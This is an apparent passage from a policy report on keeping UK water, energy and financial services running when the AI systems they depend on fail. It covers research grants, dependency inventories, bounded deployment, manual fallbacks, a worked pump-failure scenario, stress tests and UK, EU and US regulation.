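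AISI's announcement lists only the title of the Edinburgh finance project, "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", and its investigators, Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis. There seem to be no published results. Such a guide could help investors, but if many firms followed it, it might produce the correlated trading that worries the Bank of England.

Adel Bibi's team at Oxford is studying AI agents that operate computers, including agents that send emails and make bank transactions. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes plans to find out how attackers could exploit such agents and to work towards certifying them as safe. Certification could help infrastructure operators that cannot easily examine the AI they buy.

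### The Challenge Fund and the missing second phase

AISI opened another grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, four weeks before it announced the systemic awards. The fund was worth £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. It covered AI misuse, human oversight of systems that act by themselves, and the protection of critical systems from failure. Academic institutions and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Businesses such as water companies therefore could not apply in their own right, although they could for the systemic grants.

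The Challenge Fund had the same upper limit as the systemic grants, so it did not provide the larger awards that researchers had reason to expect. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* (May 2024) said that the most promising systemic proposals would become longer-term projects and might receive more money. ResearchConnect also told applicants that later calls would seek more substantial proposals. The first phase accounted for £4 million of the planned £8.5 million, leaving £4.5 million.

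There is no public sign that a second phase opened. AISI's blog index lists no further call for systemic safety proposals up to late October 2026. AISI may have extended some of the 20 projects without announcing it. The Challenge Fund was close in size to the remaining £4.5 million, but the government did not present it as a replacement.

In February 2026, AISI announced a much larger set of grants, for 60 projects under its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for that programme, more than three times the whole budget planned for systemic safety.

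## What can operators and regulators do to keep services running?

Operators can find out where they depend on AI, limit the damage it can do, and keep another way of working, even though they cannot make every AI system reliable. UK law requires banks and insurers to do much of this. AI-specific measures for water, power and telecoms companies are still mostly advice.

### An inventory of AI dependencies

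An inventory of AI systems helps to prevent hidden common-mode failures. Ten water companies might buy pump-scheduling software from four firms without knowing that all four products use the same model. To find out, each company would list the AI behind every essential service, including AI inside products it has bought, and record the underlying model, the cloud that runs it, the data it uses and who can update it. Thapa and colleagues recommend such inventories, but caution that knowing where a component came from does not prove that it will behave safely.

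Even banks, which can spend more on checking AI than most utilities can, often lack deep knowledge of the AI they buy. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Firms used outside suppliers' AI in 53% of the AI systems they rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. Most respondents (81%) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

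According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), customers know little about the risks in the AI they buy because suppliers may keep known risks confidential or be unaware of them, and because some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. A customer can use its contract to require the supplier to name the underlying model and report any change to it, but that won't reveal a risk nobody has noticed.

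An operator also cannot tell from its own list which items appear on other operators' lists, so a regulator has to combine them. The combined list would be useful to attackers too, so the regulator would have to protect it.

### Bounded deployment

Bounded deployment means using AI with deliberately limited authority, connections and possible consequences. It reduces the harm from bad output, whether the cause is an attack, an outdated manual or a flaw in the model. An AI system might read sensor data and propose a pump schedule but have no power to carry it out. Or it might control the pumps within limits that a separate, simpler controller enforces. Thapa and colleagues think bounded deployment should be the default for high-risk or irreversible actions.

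Many operators would rely on a person to approve what the AI proposes. Reed and colleagues warn that this person may start to approve suggestions without checking them. Fixed limits work better for equipment that has to react within seconds, because human approval can be too slow.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends analysing the whole system, including its human operators, before looking for hazards in the AI component itself, partly because testing can provide only limited evidence about a model whose workings are opaque. Adelard also expects that human operators may have to become "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise when an AI system is going wrong. A company that adopts AI to save on skilled staff may struggle to fill this skilled role.

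Tight limits reduce the benefits of AI, since a system that can make only small changes will also save less energy. But refusing AI altogether may be worse. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) credits AI with improving fraud detection and risk management, and Adelard describes robots that could enter parts of nuclear sites that are dangerous for people. Deploying AI within limits lets an operator keep some of these benefits while learning how the system fails.

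### Second suppliers and manual fallback

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts AI dependencies by what would happen if the AI failed. A dependency is substitutable if the operator could switch to another model or supplier in an acceptable time, and degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form without AI. If neither is possible, the dependency is irreducible, and the service would stop if the AI failed.

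A second supplier protects an operator when the first goes offline or out of business, as long as the two do not share a weakness. An inventory should reveal a shared model or cloud, but shared training data is much harder to discover. Shelby also recommends building software so that the operator can switch models. The operator would still need to test the replacement in advance, since two models can give different answers to the same question.

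A manual or simple automatic fallback is less likely to share the AI's weaknesses. Shelby counts a fallback only if the operator has enough staff who can do the work without AI and who practise doing so, and calls one that exists only on paper "fictional". HSE's ThinkSHARP project, which examines how leaving mental work to a tool affects performance, could help show how much practice people need.

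The main objection to keeping spare staff and equipment is cost, since they look wasteful in every year that the AI works. A water company that cuts them saves money, but its customers bear much of the harm from an outage. Regulators therefore have good reason to require fallbacks for the most critical services, which is where Shelby's approach would concentrate the effort.

### A bad pump schedule, hour by hour

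Suppose a water company uses AI to schedule the pumps that fill a town's reservoir. (The figures are invented.) The town uses 1 million litres an hour. One night, a faulty data feed leads the AI to forecast almost no demand, so it turns off the pumps when the reservoir holds 6 million litres. Homes on high ground will lose pressure when only 1 million litres remain, so the company has five hours to restart the pumps.

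**Detection.** The AI delivered its schedule on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only whether it is online will report no problem. Shelby calls this kind of failure silent degradation. A more useful monitor would compare the reservoir's actual level with the level expected at that hour.

The level sensor could be wrong, so control room staff spend 45 minutes checking it against a second gauge and a flow meter whose readings do not pass through the AI.

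**Handover.** The staff block the AI's commands and send an engineer to the pumping station. The engineer needs an hour to get there and switch to manual control. Restarting the pumps gradually takes another 15 minutes but avoids a surge that could burst a pipe.

**Recovery.** The company has to refill the reservoir, which the pumps can do at full power because they supply 1.5 million litres an hour, half a million more than the town uses. It also has to keep the AI's inputs and outputs as evidence and report the fault to the supplier, whose other customers may have it too. Staff should check the AI's schedules for a while before giving it control again.

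The company can choose between two detectors. One catches 99% of bad schedules but needs four hours of data. The other catches only 90%, but does so within half an hour. The table shows what happens when each detector catches the fault.

| Time since the pumps stopped | Faster detector (catches 90%) | More accurate detector (catches 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Staff confirm the fault | 1 hour 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
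| Engineer has manual control | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Pumps running again | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Water left in the reservoir | 3.5 million litres | Practically none |
| Further time to return to 6 million litres | 5 hours | 12 hours |

The faster detector would protect the company's customers from about 90 out of 100 such faults, while the more accurate one would protect them from none, because homes would lose pressure an hour before the pumps restarted. Thapa and colleagues therefore argue that the useful measure for infrastructure is the time from the start of a fault until somebody contains it, including the time people take to interpret the alarm and approve a response. Most AI security research instead reports how accurate a detector is or how fast it runs.

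Accuracy still matters, partly because false alarms cause delays. If the faster detector raised a false alarm every week, staff might become sceptical and take three and a half hours to confirm a real fault. The pumps would then restart after 5 hours 15 minutes, which is too late.

The company could also gain time without a better detector. Storing another million litres of water would give it another hour, if it could afford a larger reservoir. A remote override would save most of the engineer's travel time, but would give attackers another way in. The cheapest option might be a float switch that starts the pumps whenever the reservoir falls to 3 million litres, regardless of the AI's instructions. The switch would start them after three hours, without needing an alarm or anyone's approval.

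### Joint stress tests

A fallback that works for one company may fail when ten need it at once, because they may all be counting on the same contractor's engineers or the same water tankers. A joint stress test, in which firms respond to the same imagined failure at the same time, can expose such conflicts before a real emergency.

Finance is the sector furthest ahead, but a cross-party committee of MPs has asked regulators to do more. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) recommended in January that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. HFW's *AI in financial services* notes that the committee can advise regulators but cannot impose legal obligations.

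Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and studying how AI might affect the economy and markets. It is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might start to behave like a herd. A joint group of authorities and firms has published two scenarios of attackers using new AI technologies, which firms can use in their own tests.

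Adding AI to existing tests is cheaper and probably reaches more firms. But a cyber test usually begins with an attack, so it could miss a widely used model that starts giving bad answers after a routine update.

### AI for defenders

Defenders can use AI to detect attacks sooner and to find software flaws before attackers do. They increasingly need to do so. Shelby reports that in May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier AI models already had greater cyber capabilities than a skilled human practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost.

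The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and administration. They cover basic cyber security, AI-enabled defence of operational technology, and resilience during disruption. The coalition is an industry body that includes sellers of security products, so it has a commercial interest in AI-enabled defence. It also consulted more widely, through four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry.

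AI-assisted defence is harder to use on industrial equipment than on office computers. If it wrongly disconnects a pump controller, the water may stop, whereas the same mistake on an office computer loses someone an afternoon's work. Thapa and colleagues say that many promising defences need full access to a model, large amounts of labelled data or intrusive tests. Infrastructure operators often have old equipment, few opportunities for maintenance and little tolerance for false alarms. Finding a flaw quickly is also of limited use if a plant cannot install the fix until its next shutdown.

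Defensive AI therefore also needs limits on what it can do without human approval. An operator might let it block a suspicious remote connection immediately but require an engineer's approval before it changes anything on a controller.

### What the law requires of finance

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Binding |
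| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers to the financial sector | Binding |
| Treasury Committee recommendations | The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA | Advice |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and some of their suppliers | New duties bind only once in force |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Infrastructure operators | Advice |
| EU AI Act rules for high-risk AI | Certain AI systems used in the EU | Deferral to December 2027 provisionally agreed in May 2026 |

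The UK's operational resilience rules require financial firms to identify their important services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby explains that the rules cover AI like any other technology. But firms usually define disruption as an outage, which doesn't cover a bank's model misjudging loans for a month, so Shelby wants firms to set limits on incorrect output too.

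The critical third parties regime applies to suppliers that the Treasury has designated for direct oversight because their failure could threaten the financial system. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four, designated from 13 July 2026: the relevant UK or European companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The regime therefore covers cloud suppliers, some of which also sell AI, but no stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

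Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, Tech Monitor reports. Regulators can demand information and enforce the rules. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK finance. A water company that uses the same cloud might benefit from improvements made for banks, but the regime does not protect it directly.

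The Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, criticised the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury has since designated the major cloud providers but not the AI providers. Breeden's letter confirms that the law lets the Treasury designate an AI provider whose failure would threaten financial stability, so the omission reflects a decision about which suppliers are critical enough. The EU acted sooner, naming 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

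Oversight also costs money. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover this cost. Suppliers that have to pay may pass the cost on to their customers.

### Rules and advice for other sectors

The nearest equivalent for water, energy and telecoms is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025. It builds on 2018 regulations that already require many operators of essential services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. As introduced, the bill would extend these duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, which could include some that many utilities share. But the bill concerns network and information systems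 in general and does not specifically require a tested fallback for AI.

In December 2025, CISA, the NCSC and partner agencies in other countries published more specific advice in their joint principles for AI in operational technology. The agencies urge operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they have a good reason to use it, test and govern it properly, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The principles are not legally binding, but an operator that ignored them might have trouble justifying that decision after an accident.

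The EU AI Act will set binding requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight of high-risk AI. This category includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A pump scheduler might count if its failure would endanger people or property. The requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May to defer them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Shelby noted in July that the agreement still needed formal adoption.

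UK companies that sell such systems in the EU may have to comply, but a British water company that serves only British customers generally would not. Shelby's larger criticism is that the Act mainly addresses whether an AI system is trustworthy. A company could satisfy it with an accurate, well-documented model and still have no way to supply water when that model is unavailable.

### American proposals

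Pendleton and colleagues published their non-binding Carnegie agenda on 3 December 2026 for US governments and businesses, though they think it is relevant to other countries. They want operators to build in resilience now, before AI is too deeply embedded to remove or repair at a reasonable cost. They cite the example of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The same argument about timing applies to the water company's manual controls, which are much cheaper to keep than to reinstall.

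Another American proposal would designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the case for this in an August 2026 report, summarised in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The group argues that other sectors already depend on AI, and that one attack on AI suppliers could cascade across several industries. Designation would make federal help with security available, and the group wants CISA to lead the work.

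The choice of CISA is open to dispute because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have major roles in AI policy. The group's definition of the sector is also very broad, covering everyone who develops, trains, deploys or operates AI, along with data centres and specialised hardware. It could include banks and water companies as well as their suppliers. The UK has drawn narrower boundaries by making data centres a CNI sector and designating suppliers to the financial sector one company at a time. This makes responsibilities clearer, but regulators can overlook a shared AI supplier outside those boundaries until it fails.
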